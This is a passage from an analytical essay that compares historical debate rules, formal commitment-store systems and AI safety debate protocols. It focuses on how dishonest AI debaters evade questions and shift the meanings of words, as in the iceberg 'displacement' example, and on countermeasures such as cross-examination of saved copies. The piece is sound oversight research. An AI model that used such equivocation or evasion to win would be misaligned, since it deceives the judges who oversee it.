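He objected, for instance, to the Nyaya rule against renouncing a thesis. In the example about sound, he argued, the answerer has already lost because the questioner has shown that the answerer's reason is inconclusive. There is no need to defeat him again for asking who ever said that sound was not eternal. A Nyaya commentary replies that the answerer renounces his thesis before the questioner can press the charge, so the separate rule has a use: it stops a debater from escaping refutation by denying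 that he held the thesis.

In Dharmakirti's system, one side's fault does not automatically give the other side victory. The answerer wins only by explaining the truth, and the questioner only by removing a misunderstanding. Sasaki explains that neither side wins or loses if the answerer gives a correct proof but fails to correct the questioner for alleging a flaw that isn't there. The answerer's proof was good, but he has not made the truth clear because he left the questioner's mistake uncorrected. A debater also can't win by falsehood or trickery, even if it leaves the opponent with nothing to say.

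### Tsurton's sixteen points and Sakya Pandita's four

Translators produced a Tibetan version of the *Vadanyaya* around the middle of the eleventh century (Hugon 2012, *Clapping hands in sKyid grong?*). Tibetan logicians did not simply adopt its rules. The influential logician Chapa Chökyi Sengge (1109–1169) wrote at length about how to state a proof, but Hugon finds no systematic account of points of defeat, and no arbiter, in Chapa's main discussions of argument (Hugon 2012, *Argumentation theory in the early Tibetan epistemological tradition*).

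Tsurton Zhönu Sengge (about 1150–1210), who belonged to Chapa's tradition, provided both. Jamtsho compares Tsurton's sixteen points of defeat with the four that Tsurton's student Sakya Pandita accepted.

| Participant | Tsurton | Sakya Pandita |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Not committing to a thesis when the questioner asks for one; committing to an unsuitable thesis; committing to a thesis that is out of place; giving no reason; giving something that is not a reason; giving a proof that is out of place | Leaving out part of the proof; stating something that is not part of the proof |
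| Questioner | Asking nothing after agreeing to ask; asking an unsuitable question; asking a question that is out of place; pointing out no fault; alleging a fault that is not one; raising a fault that is out of place | Not stating the fault; alleging a fault that is not one |
| Arbiter | Not judging when the two sides disagree; judging wrongly; making a judgement that is out of place | None |
| All three | Not paying attention | None |

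Tsurton's list is more orderly than the Nyaya one. The answerer has to take up a thesis and then prove it, the questioner has to ask questions and then point out faults, and the arbiter has to judge. Each can fail at a task by not doing it, doing it badly or doing it at the wrong time. Five tasks with three failures each make fifteen points, and inattention is the sixteenth.

In the Tibetan passage that Jamtsho quotes, Tsurton also calls a question unsuitable if it is about a property of something whose existence is unproven, or about a matter that has already been proved or ruled out. The second kind could work as a rule for closing a point, though the passage doesn't say who decides that a matter is settled.

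Sakya Pandita rejected the list partly because it had no basis in the Indian treatises, his highest authority in logic. Tsurton was more independent and openly called some of Dharmakirti's arguments invalid. Sakya Pandita compared Tibetans who claimed to follow Dharmakirti while refuting him to monkeys who live in trees and foul them.

He also argued, without appealing to authority, that each of Tsurton's sixteen faults either already falls under one of the four or does not deserve defeat. This argument works well for many of the sixteen. For example, an answerer who gives no reason has plainly left out part of his proof.

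An answerer who refuses to commit to a thesis is a harder case. Sakya Pandita could say that this answerer has left out the whole proof, but someone who claims nothing has nothing to prove. Dharmakirti, in a line that Sasaki quotes, holds that there is no dispute where a debater accepts no position. By that reasoning, the debate has not begun, so the answerer has not lost it. Under Tsurton's rule, however, he loses as soon as he refuses to state a thesis.

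No one knows how often either set of rules decided an actual debate. The early Tibetan treatises prescribe how people should argue, and Hugon finds that they reveal little about how debaters argued in practice.

### Can the arbiter lose?

Tsurton acknowledged that the penalties for the arbiter were new, since he could find none in the treatises. Sakya Pandita replied that only the two debaters can win or lose, and that defeating the arbiter would have absurd consequences. Jamtsho takes him to mean an infinite regress. If the arbiter could be wrong, a second person would have to judge the arbiter, a third would have to judge the second, and no verdict would be final.

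Jamtsho asks in response why someone who has accepted the job should escape all censure for doing it badly. The regress argument doesn't settle this, because it shows only that some verdict has to be final, not that the first one does. A court of appeal can overrule a judge without an endless series of higher courts.

Tsurton's three penalties also differ in how much they need a second arbiter. To decide that an arbiter has judged wrongly, somebody has to know the right verdict, or at least know it better than he does. But anyone present can see that the two sides disagree and that the arbiter has said nothing. A penalty for not judging would therefore be easy to enforce, and it would stop an arbiter from avoiding difficult decisions. It might also push him to guess when he has good reason to be unsure.

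### Many specific penalties or a few general ones

An arbiter who doesn't understand the subject can still apply many of the specific rules. He doesn't need to know whether sound is eternal to see that the answerer has left, failed to reply or denied his own thesis. Under Dharmakirti's rules he may need to know as much as the debaters do, because he has to decide whether the answerer's reason proves the thesis and whether the questioner's objection is correct.

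Even with a longer list of faults, an arbiter has to use judgement. The last of the 22 Nyaya points covers bad reasons in general, and an arbiter can hardly recognise a false accusation without knowing whether the fault is real. Tsurton's rules about unsuitable theses and badly timed objections also leave a lot to the arbiter's discretion.

A debater may also find a trick that is not on the list. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03*, the Nyaya philosopher Jayanta said that the 22 points illustrated the general Nyaya definition of defeat and were never a complete list, and that Dharmakirti's two rules merely repeated that definition. This lets an arbiter punish new tricks, but it makes the rules harder to apply because he has to decide whether a new trick is enough like the old ones.

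The specific rules can also defeat a debater whose thesis is true. A single point of defeat loses a Nyaya debate, so an answerer can lose because he added a sensible qualification or could not think of a reply in time. Shah remarks that failing to reply is "hardly a logical point", and that breaking off a debate with an excuse is no logical point at all. This criticism is fair if a verdict is supposed to show which thesis is true, but it matters less if the rules are only meant to keep debaters answering each other.

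The same choice arises in AI debate. A judge applying Dharmakirti's rules would have to decide for itself which of the flaws the debaters alleged were real. To enforce a rule against changing the thesis, it would only have to compare a debater's current statements with their earlier ones.

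## How can a program record commitments and allow them to be withdrawn?

Medieval and Tibetan debaters relied on memory to hold each other to earlier statements. Since 1970, logicians have designed written records that a program can keep, with rules for adding and withdrawing statements. Debaters need some way to withdraw statements so that an honest debater doesn't have to keep defending a slip of the tongue, but withdrawal needs limits because the record binds nobody if debaters can take back anything at any time.

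### Hamblin's commitment store

Charles Hamblin, an Australian logician and computer pioneer, introduced the commitment store in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant's store is a public list of the statements he has made or granted and not withdrawn. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011), Mackenzie recalls that Hamblin's seminar rarely discussed fallacies and kept returning to dialogue. Hamblin thought many puzzles in logic became easier when treated as puzzles about what two speakers may say to each other.

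Hamblin acknowledged a debt to the medieval obligatio, and *Fallacies* includes a formal version of it. But Burley's answerer had to stand by every grant and denial until the questioner ended the exercise. In the main system Hamblin designed himself, either party can withdraw a statement by declaring "no commitment" to it.

A commitment store records what people have said, whatever they privately think. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of a defendant who knows he is guilty but is committed to his innocence because he maintains it. This is convenient for AI debate because a model can be held to its statements without anyone first finding out what it believes.

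Prakken reviews the systems that followed Hamblin's and finds the same basic rules throughout:

- Claiming a statement adds it to the speaker's store.
- Conceding a statement adds it too.
- Giving reasons for a statement adds the reasons. Some systems also add the statement itself, or the claim that the reasons imply it.
- Asking why leaves the speaker's store as it was.
- Retracting a statement removes it.

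Hamblin also required speakers to answer questions. In the simplest case, after one speaker asks whether something is so, the other must say that it is, that it is not, or that he isn't sure. A debater can't ignore the question or change the subject, but he can say he isn't sure every time.

Hamblin's rules allow a commitment store to contain a statement and its opposite, and leave it to the opponent to notice the conflict and act on it. Prakken once designed a system that instead required every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. A program that blocked inconsistent moves would have to detect every contradiction as soon as it arose, which is difficult. People also do contradict themselves, and if the record could not hold both statements, the opponent would not see the contradiction there.

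### Making someone resolve a contradiction

In Hamblin's system, if a speaker is committed to both a statement and its opposite, the opponent can say "resolve", and the speaker must then immediately withdraw one of them.

Mackenzie extended this in his 1979 system, which Prakken describes. An opponent can demand a resolution in two situations. If a speaker's commitments contradict each other, he has to withdraw one of those responsible. If he challenges a statement that his commitments imply, he has to accept the statement or withdraw a commitment that implies it. For example, someone who has agreed that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human can't keep asking why he should believe that Socrates is mortal.

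The invented exchange below starts from an example of Prakken's in which Paul tells Olga that his car is safe. It uses the basic rules, and when somebody gives an argument, both the conclusion and the reasons are added to that speaker's commitments.

| Move | Paul's store afterwards | Olga's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe. | Paul's car is safe | Empty |
| 2. Olga asks why. | Paul's car is safe | Empty |
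| 3. Paul replies that it has an airbag, and that every car with an airbag is safe. | Paul's car is safe; Paul's car has an airbag; every car with an airbag is safe | Empty |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag. She adds that his brother's car has one too, and asks whether that car is safe. | Paul's car is safe; Paul's car has an airbag; every car with an airbag is safe | Paul's car has an airbag; his brother's car has an airbag |
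| 5. Paul agrees about his brother's airbag but says that his brother's car is not safe. | Paul's car is safe; Paul's car has an airbag; every car with an airbag is safe; his brother's car has an airbag; his brother's car is not safe | Paul's car has an airbag; his brother's car has an airbag |
| 6. Olga demands that Paul resolve the contradiction. | No change: the same five statements | No change: the same two statements |
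| 7. Paul withdraws the claim that every car with an airbag is safe. | Paul's car is safe; Paul's car has an airbag; his brother's car has an airbag; his brother's car is not safe | Paul's car has an airbag; his brother's car has an airbag |
| 8. Olga asks again why Paul's car is safe. | No change: the same four statements | No change: the same two statements |

At move 6, Paul has to give up one of three statements: that every car with an airbag is safe, that his brother's car has an airbag, or that his brother's car is not safe. The rule lets him choose which. As with the answerer in the Tibetan debate about the mountain, the exchange shows only that he can't keep all of his commitments. Paul's own car may well be safe, and he is still committed to that claim, but he now needs a new reason for it.

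In Mackenzie's 1979 system, a claim goes into the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, and stays there until the hearer challenges it. Under that rule, Olga's store would also have contained Paul's contradiction after move 5, because she never challenged his generalisation or what he said about his brother's car. The rule stops a debater from ignoring a strong point. It also favours whoever makes the most claims, since the other side has to challenge each one or accept it.

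### What a withdrawal should cost

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that Hamblin's system lets both parties go on withdrawing commitments forever. Suppose a speaker admits that a witness is trustworthy, hears the argument built on that admission, and then says that perhaps the witness is not trustworthy. An opponent can't build a case on admissions like that. But banning withdrawal altogether would be no better, because a dispute ends only when one side gives up its thesis or its doubt.

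In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Krabbe and Douglas Walton distinguish permissive dialogues, in which people explore what they really think and may change their minds, from strict ones, which settle a single issue using what each side has openly granted. In a strict dialogue, the only retraction allowed is the one that ends the dialogue. In a permissive dialogue, the rule for retraction depends on the kind of commitment.

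| Kind of commitment | May the speaker withdraw it in a permissive dialogue? |
|---|---|
| His main thesis | Yes, but he loses the dispute about it |
| A reason he gave for something | Yes, but the rest of that argument goes too |
| Something he freely conceded | Usually, and he need not say why |
| A presumption, which stands until someone produces evidence against it | Yes, if he can justify doing so |
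| An axiom that both sides adopted for the discussion | Only by abandoning the discussion |
| An unstated commitment that he has since admitted | Not in this discussion |

A speaker has to defend the reasons he gives, but not the claims he merely concedes, since conceding a claim only allows the other side to use it. Olga has only conceded that Paul's car has an airbag, so it would be unfair of Paul to ask her how she knows.

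Krabbe wants withdrawals to be possible but "just a bit costly". When Paul gives up his generalisation at move 7, Krabbe's rule would also remove the airbag premise from the reasons he has to defend, because the two premises supported his thesis only together. The rule would also remove any further reasons he had given for the generalisation. Krabbe later accepted a correction from Chris Reed, who pointed out that an independent reason for the same conclusion should survive.

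A participant who has conceded all the premises of an argument, including the implicit ones, must concede its conclusion or withdraw a premise. If the opponent has supported that premise with a further argument, the participant must also withdraw one of that argument's premises, and so on. Eventually the participant may reach a premise that they can't withdraw, or one that their own case depends on.

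### Commitments nobody has stated

Paul said that every car with an airbag is safe. In Prakken's original example, he says only that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Walton and Krabbe's rules would then commit him to the claim that if his car has an airbag, it is safe. That claim covers only his own car, so he could call his brother's car unsafe without contradicting himself. To show a contradiction, Olga would first have to get him to state the generalisation.

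Some unstated commitments are broader than the missing premise of an argument. Krabbe calls these convictions "dark-side" commitments. Others can infer them only from a person's background or behaviour, and the person may be unaware of them. In his example, a man predicts good skating weather because the almanac forecasts it. When his opponent questions the almanac, he reminds her that she has always said she trusted it completely. She admits this, and can't withdraw the admission for the rest of the discussion. Krabbe makes the rule this strict because by withdrawing it she would be tampering with one of her own deeply held views.

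The example works because she is honest, and it doesn't show what should happen if she denies ever having trusted the almanac. It is also unclear what would count as a deeply held view for a language model, since the same model can argue whichever side of a question a developer assigns it. It is much safer to rely on a record of what a model has said in the current debate.

### Language models as record-keepers

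For decades, programs could apply these rules only to statements in a formal language, or to moves that a person had labelled by hand. Language models can now do the labelling. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, turned the framework in Prakken's review into a program called PERSUASIO, in which people and language models debate British politics in ordinary English. After each turn of up to five sentences, it updates the stores as follows:

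1. A language model labels each sentence as a claim, a reason, a demand for reasons, a neutral question, a concession or a retraction.
2. If the sentence is a claim or a reason, the model checks whether the speaker's store already contains something similar. If not, the program adds it.
3. If it is a concession, the model checks whether it accepts one of the opponent's commitments, and in particular the opponent's first claim.
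4. If it is a retraction, the model checks whether the speaker has withdrawn his own first claim, and picks out any other statements to remove.

A debater loses as soon as he concedes the opponent's first claim or withdraws his own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw. None of the six kinds of move is a demand for resolution, so Olga could point out Paul's contradiction but not force him to deal with it.

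Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates this way, 144 of them between two models. They tested the labelling separately on 60 sentences, ten of each kind. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium all scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels, averages over the six kinds and has a maximum of 1. Each model labelled about two-thirds of the sentences correctly. If errors were independent, a model with that success rate would label a five-sentence turn entirely correctly only about 13% of the time. Real debates may be easier to label than the test sentences, since they probably contain more plain claims and fewer retractions.

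Robinson and colleagues blame the low scores on confusion between demands for reasons and neutral questions. When they dropped demands for reasons from the test, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. Confusing these two moves doesn't affect the record, because neither changes a commitment store. But GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 when they dropped both, leaving the four kinds of move that add or remove commitments. Mistaking a reason for a claim matters little because both add a statement, but missing a concession can change who wins.

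The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and may do better. A more serious limitation is that Robinson and colleagues report no error rate for steps 2 to 4, so we don't know how often the stores were right. A debating model also decided for itself whether it had conceded. They chose this because people in ordinary arguments recognise their own defeats. They accept that some models may be more reluctant to do so than others, and suggest comparing the results with a neutral referee's.

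### A model that looks for contradictions

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) gives a language model Olga's job at move 6. A person states his commitments and denials, and the model looks for "tensions", sets of these statements that he can't consistently maintain together. The model's instructions describe it as the opponent in a dialogue inspired by obligationes, and Allen calls the person's initial commitment the positum. Unlike a medieval answerer, the person chooses the positum himself and is supposed to believe it.

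The person can respond to a tension by retracting a statement, refining one to remove the conflict, or disputing that there is a conflict. If he retracts or refines, the program records that he has accepted the inference behind the tension. If he disputes the conflict, the program drops the tension. Each commitment, denial and tension has its own entry on GitHub, a website for managing software projects, so anyone can look up when it appeared and how the person dealt with it.

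Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. The respondent had co-edited the PROV specifications. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges. Six of these matched difficulties that the standard's designers had faced, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. By the end, the respondent had 19 commitments and had retracted one, after remembering that another document extended what he had said.

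The result is promising, but the test involved only one session with one expert, who already knew about the difficulties. Allen presents it as a demonstration and gives no error rate. False alarms do little harm in this setting, because the expert can dismiss them, but if the model missed a contradiction, the expert would not notice it either.

The setting is also much more cooperative than a debate, because Allen's expert wanted to find the flaws in his own position. A dishonest debater with the same right to contest a tension would contest every one that might expose him, and someone else would have to decide whether he was right.

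### When are two statements the same?

A commitment store is only useful if the program can tell when a new statement matches an old one, and comparing the words isn't enough. A word can have two senses, as "the iceberg" did in the OpenAI team's physics debates, and the stored sentence alone doesn't show which one the debater meant. A debater can also make the same claim in different words. If the program stores both versions and he retracts one, he remains committed to the other.

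PERSUASIO uses a language model to make the comparison. Robinson and colleagues describe the check as a test of whether the store already implies the new statement, but in their prompt they ask whether the statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the store. These tests can give different results. For example, Paul might say that most cars with airbags are safe, and later that every car with an airbag is safe. The statements are similar, but the first doesn't imply the second. A model that went by similarity might leave the second out of the store, and Olga would then have no contradiction to point to.

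Mistakes about concessions are more serious. If the opponent's first claim is that the government should raise taxes to pay for hospitals, a debater can safely agree that hospitals need more money. A model that mistook this for agreement with the whole claim would end the debate and declare the wrong winner.

### How much follows from what someone has said?

Contradictions are harder to find than paraphrases because they may involve more than two statements. Any two of Paul's three conflicting statements are compatible. His brother's car could have an airbag and be unsafe, for instance, if airbags didn't guarantee safety. A program that compared statements only in pairs would miss the contradiction. The 19 commitments in Allen's test form 171 pairs, 969 groups of three and more than half a million groups of all sizes.

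A program also needs a rule about how far a speaker's commitments extend beyond what he has said. It can't simply apply Burley's rule of granting whatever follows to stores that may be inconsistent, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Paul's store is inconsistent after move 5, so the rule would commit him to every statement.

Mackenzie's 1979 system avoids this by counting only immediate consequences. Suppose a speaker is committed to *p*, to "if *p* then *q*", and to "if *q* then *r*". These immediately imply *q*, but not *r*, which takes a second step. If he challenges *r*, his opponent can't yet demand a resolution, but she can ask him about *q*. If he challenges *q*, she can make him accept it or withdraw a commitment. Once *q* is in his store, *r* is an immediate consequence, and she can do the same with *r*. This makes the debate longer, but the speaker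 has to answer for a consequence only once his opponent has led him through each step to it.

Allen's system is even more cautious. The expert accepted an inference from a first statement to a second and another from the second to a third, but the program does not infer the third from the first. This is largely because its record counts an inference between basic statements only if the person has accepted that very inference, apart from the trivial one from a statement to itself. Allen, however, sees the behavior as matching the designers' wish to keep the basic vocabulary separate from its extensions. A debater could exploit this rule by accepting every step of an argument but rejecting its conclusion.

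Walton and Krabbe have a procedure for deadlocks in which one party thinks the other's position implies something he refuses to concede. She can demand a strict dialogue about that point alone. If she wins it, he has to concede the point, and he can take the concession back later only by also withdrawing one of the commitments she used to win. This works well in a formal language, where the rules determine which inferences are valid. In ordinary English, the two sides may also disagree about which inferences are valid, and then a judge has to decide.

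## Would these rules stop evasive and shifting answers in AI debate?

A commitment store can show that a debater has used the same sentence twice, but a judge has to decide whether it meant the same thing both times. In 2019, the OpenAI team replaced free discussion with a strict format because dishonest debaters kept dodging questions. The debaters then evaded questions by changing what their words meant, so the team let each debater cross-examine a saved copy of its opponent.

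### The structured rules of 2019

Barnes and colleagues divided a debate into rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. A round runs as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four short claims. Together with the claim or objection they support, these may take up no more than 250 characters.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to one claim or to the way the claims fit together.
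3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its argument. An objection it concedes becomes part of its own argument.
4. If either debater has challenged an objection, a new round begins about one of the challenged objections.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or the debaters have used up a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

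The rules don't specify who picks the objection in step 4. The team let the dishonest debater pick, to be on the safe side.

In a small version of the prime-counting game, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. Two rounds later they are arguing about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10, which the judge can check by hand.

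This format makes evasion harder because a debater can't respond to an objection with a question of its own. It has to concede the objection or challenge it, and the judge no longer has to remember which objections are unanswered.

However, a concession is weaker evidence that an objection is valid than it seems. When a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that those objections were probably valid, but they doubted this was right because debaters also concede for tactical reasons. Challenging an objection helps only if the debater is more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding the objection.

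Barnes and Christiano revised the format in 2020. They added a question to each round about which overall answer the round's claims support, so that an honest debater could attack a misleading implication even if every claim was true. They also asked the judge to compare two answers to a question instead of calling a claim true or false, because neither verdict seems right for a claim like "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

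### Paying to continue

The 2020 rules also penalize recursion to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next topic. If both will, one of them is selected at random to choose it.

Barnes explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research. The judge can't tell which debater has made a mistake, but the debaters can. Suppose, for illustration, that a win is worth 100 points and a debater loses 5 points each time it chooses the topic. An honest debater who needs six rounds to reach the opponent's mistake loses 30 points but gains 100 for winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can also give up points to choose topics,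 but it will never reach a mistake that lets it recover them.

The charge also discourages forced draws. Without it, a debater who expected to lose could force a draw by steering the debate to a pointless question that nobody can settle, and a training method whose debates all end in draws is useless. But the charge doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater can spend its points well only if it knows roughly where the mistake is.

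### How a double meaning defeats the format

To establish a false conclusion, *Y*, a dishonest debater argues that an ambiguous claim, *X*, is true and implies *Y*. In one sense, *X* is true but doesn't imply *Y*, and in another, it implies *Y* but is false. The dishonest debater defends the first sense if the honest debater objects to *X*, and the second if the honest debater objects to the inference.

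In the OpenAI team's iceberg debate, *X* was the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, and *Y* was that water spills out of the tub. *X* is true of the ice alone but not of the ice and air together.

Recursion makes this trick easier. Each new round is about one objection, so the judge sees the debater defend only one of the two senses, and that defence is sound. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence the honest debater could use to explain the switch, but it uses about 220 of the 250 characters allowed. They found that such explanations did not work reliably.

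Asking which sense the debater meant isn't enough, because there are more than two. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the amount of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, or include the air that the iceberg displaces above the water. Even "weight" has two senses here, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly. When a debater can't explain a term fully in the space available, some ambiguity always remains that it can exploit.

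The team had also considered precommitment and several formal styles of argument. In all of these stricter formats, a debater that had committed to a sentence could still choose what the sentence meant. Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would need. She dropped the idea because nobody can list every reply they might need against an opponent looking for gaps.

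### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets a debater wait to ask for a commitment until it matters. The debater picks one of the opponent's earlier statements and asks about it in at most 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote the statement, answers within the same limit. The debater can then show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument.

A copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack can't choose the convenient sense of an ambiguous term. Such a copy is easy to create with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests running several copies of the model or removing the earlier messages of the debate from its context.

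In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. What happens next depends on the answer:

- If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference. More ice under the water doesn't mean that more water is pushed aside in total.
- If the copy says the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim itself, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower.
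- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rephrases the question and then shows the judge the evasive replies.

A debater may put the same question to about ten copies of its opponent and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If the opponent has no settled meaning and each copy picks between two answers at random, the chance that all ten agree is only about 1 in 500, so the opponent will almost certainly contradict itself.

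The same rule can hurt an honest debater. If its copies misread an awkward question one time in twenty, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be odd, and the opponent can show the judge only that one. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post raised a similar worry about a version for human teams, in which someone could ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates would answer differently.

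Barnes and colleagues also noticed that a debater might answer neither yes nor no, for instance by saying that the question is badly framed. They argued that the debater then shouldn't be able to use the disputed statement in its argument, because the opponent can show the judge that the debater refused to endorse it. They still thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency was the most likely way to beat cross-examination. The team reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no success rates.

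### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly increases the range of problems a debate can settle. Ordinary debate reaches PSPACE, but Barnes and colleagues report that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

Their example is a computation with a huge number of steps, each with so much in memory that the judge couldn't read a full description of even one. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and summarises the contents of memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. At least one of the two halves must contain an error. But an enormous number of exact memory states fit the halfway summary, so the debater can have one in mind when defending the first half and another when defending the second.

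With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask saved copies of the dishonest debater for individual bits of the halfway state. If the copies usually give the same answers, the dishonest debater is in effect committed to one exact state, and the honest debater knows which half of the computation to challenge. The honest debater repeats this until the dispute is about one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater then changes a bit, repeated questions to an early copy will expose the contradiction.

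This result depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the honest debater knows everything its opponent knows, including how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check.

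Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume from the start that debaters have limited power. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. A fixed number of human judgements is enough, however long the computation is. But this applies only to arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" to mean this kind of error-spotting, without saved copies.

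Training could be difficult even if the theory holds. A dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. Another open problem, according to the UK AI Security Institute, is how to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments.

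### Only three answers

How the historical rules would affect the iceberg argument is a matter of reasoning, not experiment. Suppose that the dishonest debater is the answerer and has said that water spills over because the iceberg's displacement increases. The honest debater, as questioner, states a consequence in the Tibetan style: "It follows that more water is pushed aside in total, because the iceberg's displacement increases." Each of the three permitted answers damages the dishonest debater's case:

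- "I accept" commits it to a specific claim that is false.
- "The reason is not established" contradicts its own statement that the displacement increases.
- "There is no pervasion" admits that the displacement, in its sense of the word, can increase without pushing aside more water. It then has no reason to think that any water spills.

The closed list prevents counter-questions and vague replies. The questioner doesn't have to show that "displacement" has two senses, but it does have to notice the switch and find a phrase that is harder to reinterpret, such as "in total". A skilled dishonest debater would probably accept the consequence and look for a new ambiguity while defending it. The judge, who knows little physics, would still have to decide whether the total increases.

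A closed list of replies can make an honest debater lose. Suppose the dishonest debater says, "It follows that the iceberg's displacement increases, because the ice sinks lower." This is true of the ice alone. If the honest debater accepts, the opponent can tell the judge that both sides agree the displacement increases. If the honest debater says that there is no pervasion, the opponent can show that more ice is under water and accuse it of lying. The OpenAI team told judges that a debater caught lying should lose, so that accusation could decide the debate.

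### Objecting to the question

An honest answerer therefore needs the Tibetan exception for faulty questions, which lets it refuse to answer until the questioner says which displacement is meant. It can also reject a loaded question such as "Why does the water spill over?", which assumes that the water spills.

If debaters can make this objection without penalty, they can use it to evade questions, which the closed list was supposed to prevent. In the OpenAI debates, the dishonest debater who pretended not to know what "varying" meant was in effect calling a good question faulty.

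Barnes and colleagues' reply to non-committal answers suggests a suitable penalty. A debater who says that "the iceberg's displacement" is too unclear to answer questions about shouldn't be allowed to rest its own argument on that phrase. The dishonest debater needs the phrase to reach its conclusion, so it loses the argument by refusing to answer. An honest debater who rejects a muddled question usually loses nothing, because its own case doesn't depend on the muddled wording. Aristotle's rule for ambiguous questions would also require the debater to name the senses it has in mind and answer the question in each.

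Someone still has to decide whether an objection is fair. For their experiments with people, Barnes and Christiano introduced a "question-definer", who explained what the original physics problem meant without seeing the debate. Someone in a similar role could rule on the debaters' own questions without knowing which side would benefit. But the question-definer was supposed to know no more physics than the judge, so might not realise that "displacement" has more than one sense.

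### Losing for not answering

Under the Indian rules, a debater who cannot reply to an objection loses, and so does one who changes the subject or leaves with an excuse. In the iceberg debate, these rules would stop the dishonest debater from ignoring the question about the air.

The penalty would not stop a debater from giving a poor answer. Even the counter-question about "varying" was a reply of a sort. To punish it, the judge has to decide that it wasn't a real answer, which may be hard when both sides use unfamiliar terms. The penalty therefore works much better with a closed list of three answers, because anyone can see whether a debater has given one of them.

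A penalty for silence also rewards asking too many questions. In American policy debate, many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. An AI debater can produce questions much faster than that, and an honest opponent with 250 characters might have to leave some unanswered. The 2019 limit on the total length of objections helps, and the penalty would need a similar limit on questions.

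An honest debater may not know the answer. If the rules treat "I don't know" as a failure to reply, the honest debater has to guess, but if they accept it as a reply, a dishonest debater can use it to avoid every question. One possible solution is to let debaters answer with probabilities, as Barnes and Christiano do.

They found that rewarding whichever debater gave the higher probability to the actual outcome encourages overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that honest probabilities earn the best average score. Under this rule, a debater who answers "50%" to everything would lose points whenever the opponent knew better.

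### Fixing the meaning first

Under the medieval *institutio*, the questioner could first stipulate that "displacement" means the total volume of water that the ice and the trapped air push aside. The dishonest debater's claim that the displacement increases would then be plainly false, and the debater couldn't switch to the other sense later.

This works if the questioner knows in advance which word will cause trouble. The OpenAI team learned about the trick with "the iceberg" by watching debaters use it. Definitions also count toward the debaters' tight character limit, and their own wording may be ambiguous. The 2019 rules already let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it. The judge could trust that the number stood for exactly those words, but the rules didn't stop the meaning of the words from shifting.

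It also matters who chooses the definition. A medieval questioner could make "man" mean "donkey", and a dishonest questioner in an AI debate could make "displacement" mean the displacement of the ice alone. An honest answerer would then have to agree that the displacement increases, and a judge who had forgotten the definition might take this as admitting that the water spills.

The Tibetan practice is safer because the questioner asks what the answerer means by a word without revealing why. The answerer has to choose a meaning before learning which part of the argument it will affect. Cross-examination works on the same principle, but the questioner doesn't have to ask at the start, as a Tibetan questioner must. A debater with access to saved copies can go back and ask about a word once it turns out to matter.

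### Writing everything down

On its own, a public commitment store does little against the iceberg argument, because it records the same sentence whichever sense the debater has in mind. It becomes useful once cross-examination produces a more precise statement that the program can also record, such as "'The iceberg' means only the ice".

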